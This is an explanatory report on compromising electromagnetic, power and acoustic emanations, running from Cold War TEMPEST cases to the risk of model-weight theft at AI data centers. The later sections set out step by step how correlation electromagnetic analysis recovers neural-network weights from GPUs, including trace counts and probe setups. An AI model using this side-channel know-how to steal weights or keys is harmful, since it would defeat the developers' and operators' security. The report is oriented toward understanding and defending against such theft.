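# Electromagnetic, power and acoustic leakage from AI data centers, and protection against it

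## What are compromising emanations?

Compromising emanations are signals that electronic equipment gives off by accident and that reveal the information it is processing. A computer emits radio waves, disturbs the voltage on its power cable, warms the air and makes small noises, and each of these can vary with the data inside. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *compromising emanations*, covers unintentional signals that "if intercepted and analyzed, would disclose the information" passing through the equipment.

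Engineers at Bell Laboratories discovered compromising emanations by accident during the Second World War. Governments have since protected classified equipment against them under the cover name TEMPEST, which refers to both the study of these signals and the resulting standards. According to *Tempest / Data Security*, an undated overview from the engineers' association IEEE, most of the emission limits and test procedures remain classified. Public knowledge therefore comes from physics, academic experiments and a few declassified documents.

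Crypto Museum, an online collection on cipher machines, lists seven recognised kinds of emanation: radio waves, conduction along nearby wires, magnetic fields, modulation of the power line, sound, vibration through the ground, and light. Heat, which is not on the list, changes slowly and carries little detail, but in a large data center it tracks how hard the machines are working.

### Why electronics leak

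A digital chip represents ones and zeros as two voltages. To change a bit, a transistor charges or discharges the wire it drives, which takes a short pulse of current. The changing current creates a changing magnetic field, which creates a changing electric field, and the two travel outward as a radio wave. Sharper pulses contain higher frequencies. *Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in TEMPEST-Compliant Equipment Design* (Talîmbă-Mengu, Stănculescu et al., 2025) reports that the harmonics of ordinary digital signals reach well into the gigahertz range, even when the clock is slow. At 1 GHz the wavelength is 30 cm, and a piece of metal a quarter of that length, about as long as a track on a circuit board, makes a decent antenna.

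The pulses are informative because their size depends on the data. Anderson (2020) reports in *Side Channels*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that in the kind of chip found in smartcards, each line of an internal bus that changes state can shift the current by several hundred microamps for several hundred nanoseconds. If the bus carries the byte 10110010 and then 10110011, one line flips. If the second byte is 01001101 instead, all eight lines flip and the pulse is roughly eight times as large. An observer of the total current learns how many bits changed but not which ones, so recovering the values usually takes many recordings and a set of guesses to test against them.

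Fast links inside a server send each signal down a pair of wires with opposite polarity, so that the two fields nearly cancel. The cancellation is never perfect and leaves a current that runs the same way along both wires. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues treat this current as central to the problem because it readily turns cables and metal cases into antennas.

The current that a power supply draws from the mains rises and falls with this switching. Capacitors smooth out the fastest changes, but slower ones remain, so a burst of heavy computation can be detectable on the supply cable even where single operations are not. *TEMPEST*, a partly declassified history from the US National Security Agency, records an early case in which the voltage on the power lines of rotor cipher machines fluctuated with the number of rotors moving. Radio-frequency signals also jump from one conductor to another.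 According to the same history, conductors such as telephone lines and water pipes can pick up an emission and carry it for a mile or more, compared with half a mile or more through the air in some cases. Those distances describe the electromechanical equipment of the mid-twentieth century and are not estimates for a modern GPU.

Electronic components hum because electrical forces move them. Current through a coil exerts a magnetic force on its windings and core. The ceramic in many capacitors swells and shrinks slightly with voltage, which flexes the circuit board beneath it. Voltage regulators, which reduce the supply voltage to the level a processor needs, contain many coils and capacitors. When the processor's load changes at an audible rate, the regulator can give off a faint whine. Lecture slides from the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) describe this "coil whine" as a possible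 source of information about the running software. IEEE also lists cooling fans and disk drives as a lower-bandwidth channel.

### Accidental signals, implants and covert channels

News stories about computers that leak secrets by radio often run together attacks that ask very different things of the attacker.

In passive interception, the attacker only listens to whatever the equipment happens to emit. He never touches the equipment and leaves no trace. Government vocabulary divides this further. In *Soft Tempest*, Anderson and his colleague Markus Kuhn use "Tempest" narrowly for stray radio signals and "Hijack" for secrets that have leaked onto an electrical line within the attacker's reach. "Nonstop" refers to a related accident, in which a nearby transmitter such as a mobile phone induces currents in the equipment, which radiates them again with data imprinted on them.

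NIST defines an implant as a device or modification "designed to gain unauthorized interception of information-bearing emanations". Anderson describes modern ones that clip into a keyboard cable and look like a connector. A retro-reflector is an implant that modulates and reflects a radio beam aimed at it from outside, so it needs little or no power of its own. To use any implant, an attacker has to get the hardware into the building, or into the supply chain before delivery.

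In a covert channel, hostile code or hardware inside the system deliberately sends a signal over a path not meant for communication. An example from Anderson shows how closely this can resemble accidental leakage. In 1972 he learned to program on an IBM 1401, which had a 1.5 MHz clock. A radio tuned to that frequency in the machine room gave a loud whistle that varied with the data, and some people used the sound to debug their programs. A school friend then wrote a set of subroutines of different lengths and called them in sequence to make the computer play a tune. The whistle and the tune involved the same hardware and radio, but the whistle was a side effect of running any program, while the tune needed a program written to produce it.

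The range and speed of a covert channel are poor guides to what an eavesdropper would get from accidental emissions, because malware can choose a slow, strong, repetitive signal and add error correction. An attacker who already has code running on the machine that holds the secret has also overcome much of the difficulty of stealing it by other means.

### How far a signal carries

Engineers measure the weakening of a signal in decibels (dB). The number of decibels between two powers is ten times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so 10 dB is a factor of 10, 20 dB a factor of 100 and 30 dB a factor of 1,000. Successive losses can therefore be added in decibels instead of multiplied. Kuhn calculates in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005) that a signal in free space weakens by 20 dB when the distance increases tenfold. If an emission is measured 1 m from a device and an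 eavesdropper is 100 m away behind a wall of 200 mm concrete block, the signal loses 40 dB over the distance and about 7 dB through the wall, according to a figure Kuhn quotes. With a total loss of 47 dB, the eavesdropper's antenna receives about one fifty-thousandth of the power it would have received at 1 m.

Signal loss in real buildings varies widely. Kuhn cites losses of 5 to 45 dB at VHF frequencies (30–300 MHz), and has himself seen the field vary by as much as 20 dB within a metre. He therefore argues that a protection standard should not rely on walls for more than about 5 dB of attenuation.

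The 20 dB rule holds only in the far field, where the signal travels as a wave. Close to the source, in the near field, field strength can fall with the square or cube of distance, and a cube law costs 60 dB for every tenfold step. For a source much smaller than a wavelength λ, the boundary lies at about λ/2π, which Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues put at roughly half a metre for 100 MHz and 5 cm for 1 GHz. For a source whose largest dimension D is comparable with the wavelength or bigger, the usual boundary is

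2D²/λ

Beyond that distance, waves from different parts of the source arrive nearly in step, and the field's pattern stops changing noticeably with distance. For a 30 cm cable at 1 GHz, the boundary is 0.6 m away. If a 2 m rack radiated as a single antenna at the same frequency, the boundary would be about 27 m away. So no simple rule converts a probe reading taken a few centimetres above a chip into the signal an antenna would pick up across the street.

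### Noise, and the most a signal can carry

A weak signal is still readable if the background is quieter. The quantity that counts is the signal-to-noise ratio, S/N. For an eavesdropper Kuhn writes it as

S/N = (E × Ga × Gp) / (ad × aw × En × fr)

The numerator contains E, the strongest field that a test standard lets the device emit; Ga, the gain of the eavesdropper's antenna; and Gp, the gain from signal processing. The denominator contains ad, the loss from distance; aw, the loss from walls; En, the background radio noise at the antenna; and fr, the noise that the receiver adds. Kuhn works in field strengths, so squaring the result gives a ratio of powers. The defender controls E, the distance and the walls, while the eavesdropper controls the antenna, the receiver and the processing, and can use them to raise the ratio considerably. Kuhn calculates that six small directional antennas,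 in an array 1.3 m across that would fit behind a window or in a van, give about 16 dB of gain.

An eavesdropper can gain more by averaging. When a signal repeats, they can line up the repetitions and add them. The signal grows while the random noise partly cancels, so N repetitions improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log₁₀ N decibels. A thousand repetitions yield 30 dB, enough to offset a roughly thirtyfold increase in distance. Computer screens are among the easiest targets to demonstrate because they redraw the same picture many times a second. Averaging can also help recover a key or a model weight that the machine uses repeatedly, if the eavesdropper can align the recordings, but not a number that crosses a wire only once.

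The Shannon–Hartley formula turns bandwidth and noise into a ceiling on information:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth in hertz, S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power, and C the capacity in bits per second. If the noise is Gaussian, the standard model of random noise, no method of encoding or decoding can reliably carry more than C bits per second through the channel. With a bandwidth of 50 MHz, C is 50 million bits per second when the signal and noise have equal power, and about 720,000 when the signal has a hundredth of the noise power. Averaging repeated transmissions does not raise this limit, because a thousand repetitions take a thousand times as long.

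An accidental signal will normally fall far short of the ceiling because nobody designed it to be received. Gabrielson's *What is TEMPEST?* describes emanations as inadvertent telemetry systems. Much of what they carry will also concern operations that don't interest the eavesdropper.

### From the chip to the street

Signals can leave an AI data center at every level, from the chip to the site's outside connections, but this does not mean that someone outside could read secrets from them. The chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to do many multiplications at once. If it draws a kilowatt at about one volt, the current is about a thousand amperes. The fields from that current are strongest within centimetres, near the voltage regulators, which also whine. Several GPUs sit in a server, a metal box whose vents and cable openings let radio waves out. Servers fill a rack, where copper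 cables can act as antennas and fans add noise. Racks that operators install and network as one unit form a pod, and pods fill a hall, whose walls weaken radio waves and sound by amounts that depend on the building. The power feed runs from the utility's line through transformers and backup batteries to the racks. It reflects the load of the whole site and extends past the fence. The coolant loop carries heat to outdoor equipment, where temperature, pump noise and fan speed all follow the workload, and its metal pipes can conduct electrical signals. Optical fibre links the racks and leaves the building. The glass carries no current and emits no radio waves, but the electronics at each end do both.

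### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The research organisation RAND (2024) singles them out because they are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief with a full copy avoids that expense. He needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and he can then use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A state could use a rival's best system for its own military, intelligence or industrial purposes.

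RAND grades defences by the attacker they can likely stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, of which the top nations can run more than a hundred a year.
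- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The definition of SL5 is less strict than the others, since it requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. In mid-2024 RAND judged that level out of reach. Its experts also disagreed about the top two levels, and some held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's benchmarks first include protection against simple TEMPEST attacks at SL4.

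Attackers may want a model's weights, but they may also want other information that is far smaller. RAND estimates the size of frontier models in terabytes, while an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. A cryptographic key can be 256 bits long, and whether a training run is under way takes one bit to convey. The table shows the minimum time each would take to leak at one bit per second and at the maximum rate calculated above for a 50 MHz signal a hundred times weaker than the noise. The ten kilobytes for a model's design are an illustrative figure.

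| Prize | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 720,000 bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (one terabyte) | 8 trillion bits | about 250,000 years | about four months |
| Model design (ten kilobytes) | 80,000 bits | 22 hours | a tenth of a second |
| Cryptographic key | 256 bits | about four minutes | under a millisecond |
| Whether a training run is under way | 1 bit | one second | under a millisecond |

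Anderson recalls that designers of classical high-security systems considered it a good result to limit a covert channel to one bit per second. He points out that this rate would make it hard to leak many satellite images but trivial to leak a 256-bit key. A key can be worth as much as the file it protects, but only to a thief who also has the encrypted file, and the thief would still need another route to get those terabytes out.

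## What have states collected this way?

In the publicly known cases, most of which date from the Cold War, governments used compromising emanations mainly to read one another's diplomatic and military messages. *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on computers* (Kuhn, 2002) traces the practice to the First World War, when the German army used valve amplifiers to listen to British, French and Russian field telephones across the front lines. Those telephones sent their return current through the ground, where a listener could pick it up without reaching the wire.

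### The Bell mixer

The case that first alarmed the US military involved Bell Telephone's 131-B2 mixer, which encrypted teleprinter messages. The machine combined each five-bit character with five random bits from a paper tape, as the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology explains. If the tape is truly random and operators never reuse it, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the text from the encrypted message, however much computing power he has. But the machine still had to handle the unencrypted text.

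In 1943 a Bell researcher testing one of these mixers noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. When he looked more closely, he could read the message from the spikes. Bell told the Army's Signal Corps, which doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field and asked for proof. According to the NSA history, Bell's engineers then set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 m) across the street from a Signal Corps cipher center. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text the center had been processing.

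The interception was purely passive, because the engineers did not enter the center or tamper with anything in it. The manufacturer was testing its customer's equipment, so the test is not evidence that an enemy was doing the same. The account was written almost thirty years after the test. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, identifies it as an article that Jeffrey Friedman wrote for the NSA's journal *Cryptologic Spectrum* in 1972.

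Bell built a shielded and filtered version of the mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the casing trapped heat and made maintenance difficult. Instead, the Signal Corps advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. That gave a radius of only 50 feet, although Bell had just read the traffic from 80 feet away. After the war, the Army largely forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 while experimenting with the same mixer, and reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line (Cipher Machines and Cryptology gives half a mile). Filters addressed the leakage along the line but not the radio emissions. US engineers then examined every other cipher machine they had and found that all of them radiated. This work led to the TEMPEST standards.

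### Embassies in Moscow and London

American officials soon had reason to think that the Soviet Union knew about the effect too. In 1954 the Soviets published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters made less interference. In 1962 an officer at a small US intelligence post in Japan found a concealed antenna under the eaves of a hospital carport, perhaps 100 feet from his cipher center. It was gone the next day. In 1964 the Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy and a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area.

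These finds are suggestive, but none shows that anyone recovered a message. Easter (2021) claims in *The impact of 'Tempest' on Anglo-American communications security and intelligence, 1943–1970* that the Soviets did read the encrypted traffic of Western embassies in Moscow through their emissions. At the British embassy, they used the sound and radio signals from its Rockex cipher machine. According to Easter, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, used the same method, particularly against developing countries and NATO allies.

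Peter Wright, the first scientific officer of Britain's security service MI5, described two such British operations in his memoir *Spycatcher*. The first, ENGULF, took place in 1956, the year of the Suez crisis. The British used a bugged telephone to listen to the Hagelin machine, a mechanical cipher device with rotating wheels, at the Egyptian embassy in London. According to an online *Book Review* of the memoir, they listened as the operator set up the machine each morning. The settings were the key, so a short recording at the right moment could let them decrypt the messages that followed.

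RAND, citing Easter, credits the CIA with an operation against an Egyptian cipher machine. The agency reportedly analyzed a machine for emanations, then detected them through microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy. RAND gives neither the city nor the date. The London operation was British. Crypto Museum and David Anderson, in the *Literary Review*, both list it among Wright's projects at MI5. The microphones were also in different places, so the CIA case was probably a separate operation, although one account could be a garbled version of the other.

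Either way, somebody had to put a microphone close to the machine. NSA engineers found that even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording.

The second operation, STOCKADE, relied on electrical leakage and needed no microphone. In 1960, according to Kuhn, MI5 and GCHQ found that a telex cable carrying encrypted messages from the French embassy in London also carried a faint high-frequency copy of the plain text, which had leaked onto the outgoing line. Crypto Museum reports that the British could read the embassy's cipher traffic from 1960 to 1963. Anderson points out that the British government was first considering membership of the European Economic Community during this period. The cable ran into a telephone network that the British state owned, an advantage few attackers have.

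Wright also worked on RAFTER, a 1958 operation that located Soviet agents' radio receivers. A typical receiver uses an oscillator to help it tune to a station, and this leaks a weak signal. MI5 could detect that signal at a distance and learn that someone was listening. MI5 didn't need to recover any text, which made the job much easier.

The accounts of all three operations rely heavily on Wright's word. A book review in the CIA's journal (CIA, 2025) calls him "a gifted but prideful and irascible technologist" who resented established scientists. Easter's research makes the general practice credible but doesn't confirm every detail of the memoir.

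### The Great Seal bug and Project Gunman

On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in his residence until 1952, when the State Department discovered a microphone inside. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, reports that the Soviets could turn the microphone on at will, that searchers could not detect it unless it was in use, and that the Soviets listened to the ambassador's conversations for six years. The device had no battery. The Soviets aimed a radio beam at it, and speech in the room moved a thin membrane, which changed the reflected signal. According to the CIA's review, Wright worked out how the device operated.

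The Great Seal bug showed that a retro-reflector could work for years in an ambassador's residence. It picked up speech rather than the by-products of a machine, so strictly speaking it did not exploit compromising emanations.

Project Gunman was the NSA's search for bugs in the equipment of the US embassy in Moscow. According to Crypto Museum, French intelligence warned the United States after finding a bug in a teleprinter at the French embassy in Moscow in January 1983. NSA analysts examined that device later in the year and concluded that the Soviets were probably bugging American equipment too. In 1984 the NSA replaced about ten tons of equipment at the embassy and shipped the old machines to the United States to X-ray them. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter, and X-rays of the whole machine showed circuits inside a metal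 bar that ran along its length.

Investigators eventually found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 in the Moscow embassy and three in the consulate in Leningrad. The first had been shipped in October 1976 and the last arrived in January 1984. The Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right letter over the paper, and six small arms control its position. Maneki describes how the implant exploited this:

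1. The Soviets replaced the arms with non-magnetic ones that had a strong magnet in the tip.
2. Sensors in the bar detected which arms moved at each keystroke.
3. The implant turned each movement into a four-bit code and stored up to eight of them.
4. When the store was full, a transmitter sent the codes to a nearby listening post in a short burst at 30, 60 or 90 MHz.

Four bits allow only 16 combinations, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so some characters shared a code. NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets had probably used the statistics of language to tell them apart. The implant also missed spaces, backspaces and hyphens, because the ball doesn't move for them.

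Nobody noticed the implants for eight years because their bursts were too short for the inspectors' older spectrum analyzers and were in the same band as Soviet television stations. The Soviets could also switch the implants off by remote control when an inspection team arrived. In 1978 a technician X-rayed typewriters, but only the motor and the power components, where he expected to find a modification. The implants of that time ran on batteries and did not alter those parts.

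Soviet intelligence most likely installed the devices while Soviet customs held the typewriters. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install each one. Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned. The FBI tried to establish who had used the bugged machines and where, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

### Van Eck and the leaked catalogue

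In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, which RAND credits as the first unclassified paper on such attacks, although a 1970 RAND report by Willis Ware had already mentioned the problem. Van Eck reconstructed the picture on a computer screen from its stray radio waves, without access to the computer, using an ordinary television receiver and some inexpensive additions. He thought this was possible over several hundred metres. His paper showed that people outside government could carry out such an attack, but it is not evidence that a government had. Researchers have since repeated the attack on more modern screens.

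In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published leaked pages from an internal NSA catalogue of surveillance equipment. Several items were retro-reflectors, including one that fitted inside a monitor cable. An operator would aim a radar beam at the cable, the video signal would modulate the reflection, and a receiver would turn the reflection back into a picture. These devices applied the principle of the Great Seal bug to the data in a machine. The catalogue is evidence of a government capability, but no victim is known. It lists products and their prices, and does not record where anyone used the devices or what they collected.

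### What the record supports

| Case | Type | Access the attacker needed | Distance | What it yielded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell mixer, 1943 (test) | Passive | A room across the street | 80 feet | About 75% of the text |
| Egyptian embassy, London, 1956 | Passive, through a planted microphone | A bugged telephone near the machine | Within earshot | Cipher settings |
| French embassy, London, 1960–63 | Passive | The outgoing cable | Unpublished | Diplomatic messages |
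| Great Seal bug, 1945–52 | Illuminated implant | A gift on the wall and a radio beam | Unpublished | Speech |
| Gunman, 1976–84 | Implant | Half an hour with each typewriter, and a listening post | "Nearby" | Typed text |
| Van Eck, 1985 (demonstration) | Passive | None | Up to several hundred metres | Screen images |
| NSA catalogue, published 2013 | Illuminated implants | A device in the equipment and a radar beam | Unknown | No recorded operation |

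The evidence is strongest for implants. Investigators removed 16 from American typewriters, drew their circuits and worked out how they transmitted. For passive interception, the Varick Street test is good evidence that the physics works. The evidence of actual espionage is thinner and consists of a disputed memoir, some historical research and the remains of antennas. Only one operation using an illuminated implant has been confirmed, and it collected speech.

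Implants are easier to find than passive operations, so these cases don't show that states prefer them. If the Soviets had read the embassy's typewriters from across the street with a good antenna, the NSA could have X-rayed every machine and found nothing wrong. Passive operations become known mainly when a participant talks or an archive opens, and agencies have good reason to keep a successful method secret. Even the Gunman implants stayed hidden until an ally gave a warning.

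This history is also biased in the other direction, because much of it was written by officials whose job was to protect communications and who had an interest in the threat seeming serious. Maneki quotes an engineer who recalled that Gunman had radically improved the NSA's standing with the people responsible for embassy security. RAND quotes a claim in a 1988 US Navy manual that foreign governments continually attack American facilities to exploit compromising emanations, but the quoted passage gives no example.

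Much less is publicly known about what states have collected this way since 2013. RAND's 2024 survey of ways to steal model weights includes recent work on side channels, but this work consists of laboratory experiments, and the only specific spying operation the survey describes under that heading is the Egyptian one. RAND also listed a few advanced methods because several experts said states had used them in operations that remain secret, but it doesn't identify those methods.

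For computers with no network connection, there is better recent evidence of states using USB devices than of states collecting emanations. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 pieces of malware that reached isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years, all suspected state projects. According to RAND, attackers typically use USB drives to get data out of such networks too. This shows that capable states often have an easier way in than emanations, but not that they have given up on emanations, since malware leaves traces that researchers can find.

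### What carries over to a GPU hall

Of these methods, tampering applies most directly to AI data centers. Servers pass through factories, warehouses, freight companies and customs before they reach a data center, and each stop could give an attacker the half hour that the Soviets needed. A server also has plenty of power to run an implant. RAND describes a more ambitious precedent, in which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. This gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades, without having to intercept individual shipments.

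Finding a tampered machine in a data center would be easier in one respect than it was in the Moscow embassy, because a data center buys thousands of identical servers, which an inspector can compare with one another. The embassy had no central inventory, and the NSA often found that the diagrams didn't match the equipment. But the number of servers in a data center makes it hard to find the few that were modified. If an attacker modified 16 servers out of 100,000 and the operator took apart 1,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one modified server would be about 15%.

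The inspector also has to look in the right place. Many of the NSA's specialists expected the Moscow bug to be in the cipher machines, but it was in a typewriter, which handled the text before encryption. In a data center, the equivalent might be an administrator's keyboard or a server's management controller rather than a GPU.

The listening-post cases apply less well to data centers, because an embassy is close to the worst possible site to protect. In Moscow the Soviets controlled the neighbouring buildings, the utilities and the customs service. A developer that builds in its own country can choose a remote site and own the land around it, and the US government later relaxed its TEMPEST requirements for domestic facilities. A foreign agency would have to rent a room, park a vehicle or hide a receiver within range. But signals can also leave on a cable, as they did in STOCKADE, and a data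 center's power line could carry them.

The machines have changed the most. A wartime teleprinter handled a few characters per second, and the mixer produced a distinct spike each time it stepped. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time and switch more than a billion times a second, so their signals overlap, and other GPUs in the rack add more. US policy in the early 1950s treated overlapping signals as protection. It allowed a site that couldn't control the ground for 200 feet around it to run at least ten teleprinters at once instead. Thousands of GPUs should hide one another's details far better than ten teleprinters could, but they would do little to hide that the hall is busy, which is the simpler kind of signal RAFTER depended on.

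The old operations also benefited from intercepting language, because context helps fill gaps. A reader can make sense of a message with a quarter of the letters missing, and the Soviets could tell from context which of two letters a typist had probably struck. Model weights have no spelling or grammar to help fill gaps. A cryptographic key has none either, but it is short enough for guesswork. If an eavesdropper recovers three quarters of a 256-bit key and knows which bits are missing, the other 64 bits have about 18 billion billion possible values, which a state with a large computing cluster could search.

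A typist striking five keys a second would have given a Gunman implant about 20 bits per second to send. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds to send, but a model's weights would take far too long. A modern implant could transmit much faster, but longer or stronger transmissions are easier to detect. In 1956 the British went after the cipher settings rather than the messages, and an attacker outside a GPU hall would have the same reason to go after encryption keys.

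## Can model weights be read from a GPU's radio emissions?

Researchers have recovered model weights from small GPUs by holding a radio probe close to the electronics, and one team has picked up hints of individual weights from a metre away. The only complete network they extracted was a toy network with ten weights; otherwise, they recovered only part of a network. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues write that they know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model, even from a small device in the attacker's possession.

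These attacks rely on the chip using the same weights each time it runs a trained model. An attacker can record many runs and look for a pattern they share.

### Correlation electromagnetic analysis

The attack on weights is an adaptation of attacks on cipher keys in devices such as smartcards. A neural network consists of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products. The chip keeps the running total in a register, a small store inside the processor, and overwrites it after each step:

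new total = old total + weight × input

The strength of the radio signal depends partly on how many bits flip. Someone who knows the old total and the input can work out how many bits would flip for any value the weight might have. The attack, called correlation electromagnetic analysis, then runs as follows:

1. The attacker gives the network an input he knows and records the field near the chip while it runs. One such recording is a trace. He repeats this with many different inputs.
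2. He finds the moment in the traces when the chip handles the weight he wants, usually by practising on an identical device with weights he has chosen himself.
3. He lists every plausible value of the weight. For each guess, he calculates how many bits should have flipped with each input.
4. For each guess, he calculates the correlation between the predicted flips and the measured signal over all the traces. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.
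5. He ranks the guesses. With enough traces, the true value should come first, which researchers call rank 0.
6. He uses the recovered weight to calculate the new total and moves on to the next weight, often in the same traces.

Suppose a weight is an eight-bit whole number from 0 to 255, and its true value is 11. The register starts at zero. An input of 3 changes it to 3 × 11 = 33, which is 100001 in binary, so two bits flip. The table shows the predictions for five inputs and three of the 256 possible guesses, along with invented measurements with some noise.

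| Input | Flips if weight is 7 | Flips if weight is 11 | Flips if weight is 12 | Measured signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 55 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 59 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 59 |
| 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 61 |
| 23 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 63 |
| Correlation with signal | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.17 | |

Of these three guesses, 11 fits best by a wide margin. But 22, 44, 88 and 176 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many of them are ones. These guesses can be told apart when the register starts from a known total other than zero, as it usually does for every weight after the first.

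Real signals are much noisier. With N traces, even a wrong guess shows a correlation of about 1/√N by chance. For a true correlation ρ to be four times that large, the attacker needs about 16/ρ² traces, which is 64 if ρ is 0.5 and 160,000 if ρ is 0.01. Most published attacks on GPUs needed hundreds of thousands of traces or more, which suggests that the predicted flips explained only around a ten-thousandth of the variation in the signal.

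Attacks on a quiet chip need far fewer traces. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight from a microcontroller's power consumption, rather than its radio emissions. The microcontroller ran at 7.37 MHz, a few hundred times slower than a modern GPU. The attack found the exact value in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more. The closest competing candidates were the true weight divided by powers of two, much like the ties in the toy example.

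The conditions strongly favoured the attack. The network had only 67 weights, and Fillo and colleagues attacked just one, the first that the chip used. They had recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board, and did not test whether those traces would help them attack another board. The program also did its floating-point arithmetic in software, which spread one multiplication over many clock cycles. So 32-bit precision does not protect a weight if the signal is clear enough, but getting such a signal from a GPU is difficult.

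### BarraCUDA

Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to report recovering weights from an Nvidia GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked a Jetson Nano, a small computer for products such as cameras and robots. The network had two layers with five weights each, and the team knew its design and inputs. They placed a probe between two capacitors near the chip and collected 15 million traces over ten days. They reported extracting all of the network's weights and biases (constants that each layer adds to its totals).

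Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) presented the peer-reviewed version of BarraCUDA at the USENIX Security conference. By then their target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network used in practice, but with random weights instead of trained ones. On the Jetson Nano, where the weights were 16-bit numbers, they tested about 35,000 candidates for each weight. They report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, which took up to 20 million traces. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, they extracted 316 parameters from the first layer, using 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million.

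The team removed the heatsinks and cooled the boards with an external fan. The GPU's clock was unsteady, so they had to align the traces before comparing them. In the first version of the experiment, only about 40% of the traces showed the same pattern in the second layer.

Running more calculations in parallel did little to hide the weights. When Horvath and colleagues made the Orin Nano process 16 inputs together instead of one, the number of threads (separate streams of calculation) in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough to recover the weights. They explain that a small GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once, so much of the extra work runs later instead of overlapping. A data-center GPU can run many more threads at once, so this result does not apply to it.

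Nvidia classified the vulnerability as low severity and advised customers to prevent physical access to their systems. That advice is sensible for a data center but of little use to a company whose model runs on cameras its customers own.

### Kraken at close range

Large models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply blocks of numbers at once. BarraCUDA had attacked the GPU's general-purpose units. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores on a Jetson Orin Nano. The target network had two layers, each with 32 kernels, which are small grids of nine weights that the network slides across an image. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer.

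Kraken improved on BarraCUDA in two ways. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, known as warps, and in the instruction that Kraken attacks, each weight multiplies 16 different inputs at the same time. BarraCUDA predicted the bit flips from one of these calculations and treated the rest as noise. Kraken adds up the predicted flips from all 16, so the rest become part of the signal. Kraken also combines the signals from two or three of the moments during a run when a sliding kernel applies the same weight.

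For the first improvement alone, the paper gives averages of both 300,000 and 100,000 traces per weight without reconciling them. With three moments combined, the true value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces. BarraCUDA needed an average of 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, so the typical gain on that computer was threefold at most, although Horvath and colleagues compare their averages with "millions of traces" for BarraCUDA. Kraken achieved this gain with the clock at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz, and against hardware that was harder to attack.

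The team also had to choose the network's inputs, because each register received the sum of four products and its bit flips depended on four weights together. Four 8-bit weights have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The team set three of the four inputs to zero, which removed three weights from the sum and left 256 possible values to test for the fourth.

### Kraken from a metre away

For the distance test, Horvath and colleagues used an unmodified RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They tuned a software-defined radio to 2,565 MHz, the GPU's standard boost clock. They assumed that data inside the chip slightly changes the strength of the clock's radio wave, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio signal. In their farthest test, the antenna was 100 cm from the chip, with a pane of glass in between.

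The experiment used 4,000 different inputs and recorded each one 500 times, for 2 million traces. Averaging the 500 recordings of each input improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 27 dB.

The team tried to recover one weight from each of three weight matrices in the first layer. On this card, a register receives the sum of eight products, and the team assumed they already knew the other seven weights. That left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The true value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

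Random guessing would put the true value in the top twelve about once in 425 attempts, so three such results would be very unlikely by luck if the team had picked the weights in advance. However, the paper presents them as examples and does not give a success rate over many weights. The third result still left twelve possible values, and a real attacker would not know that the true one was among them.

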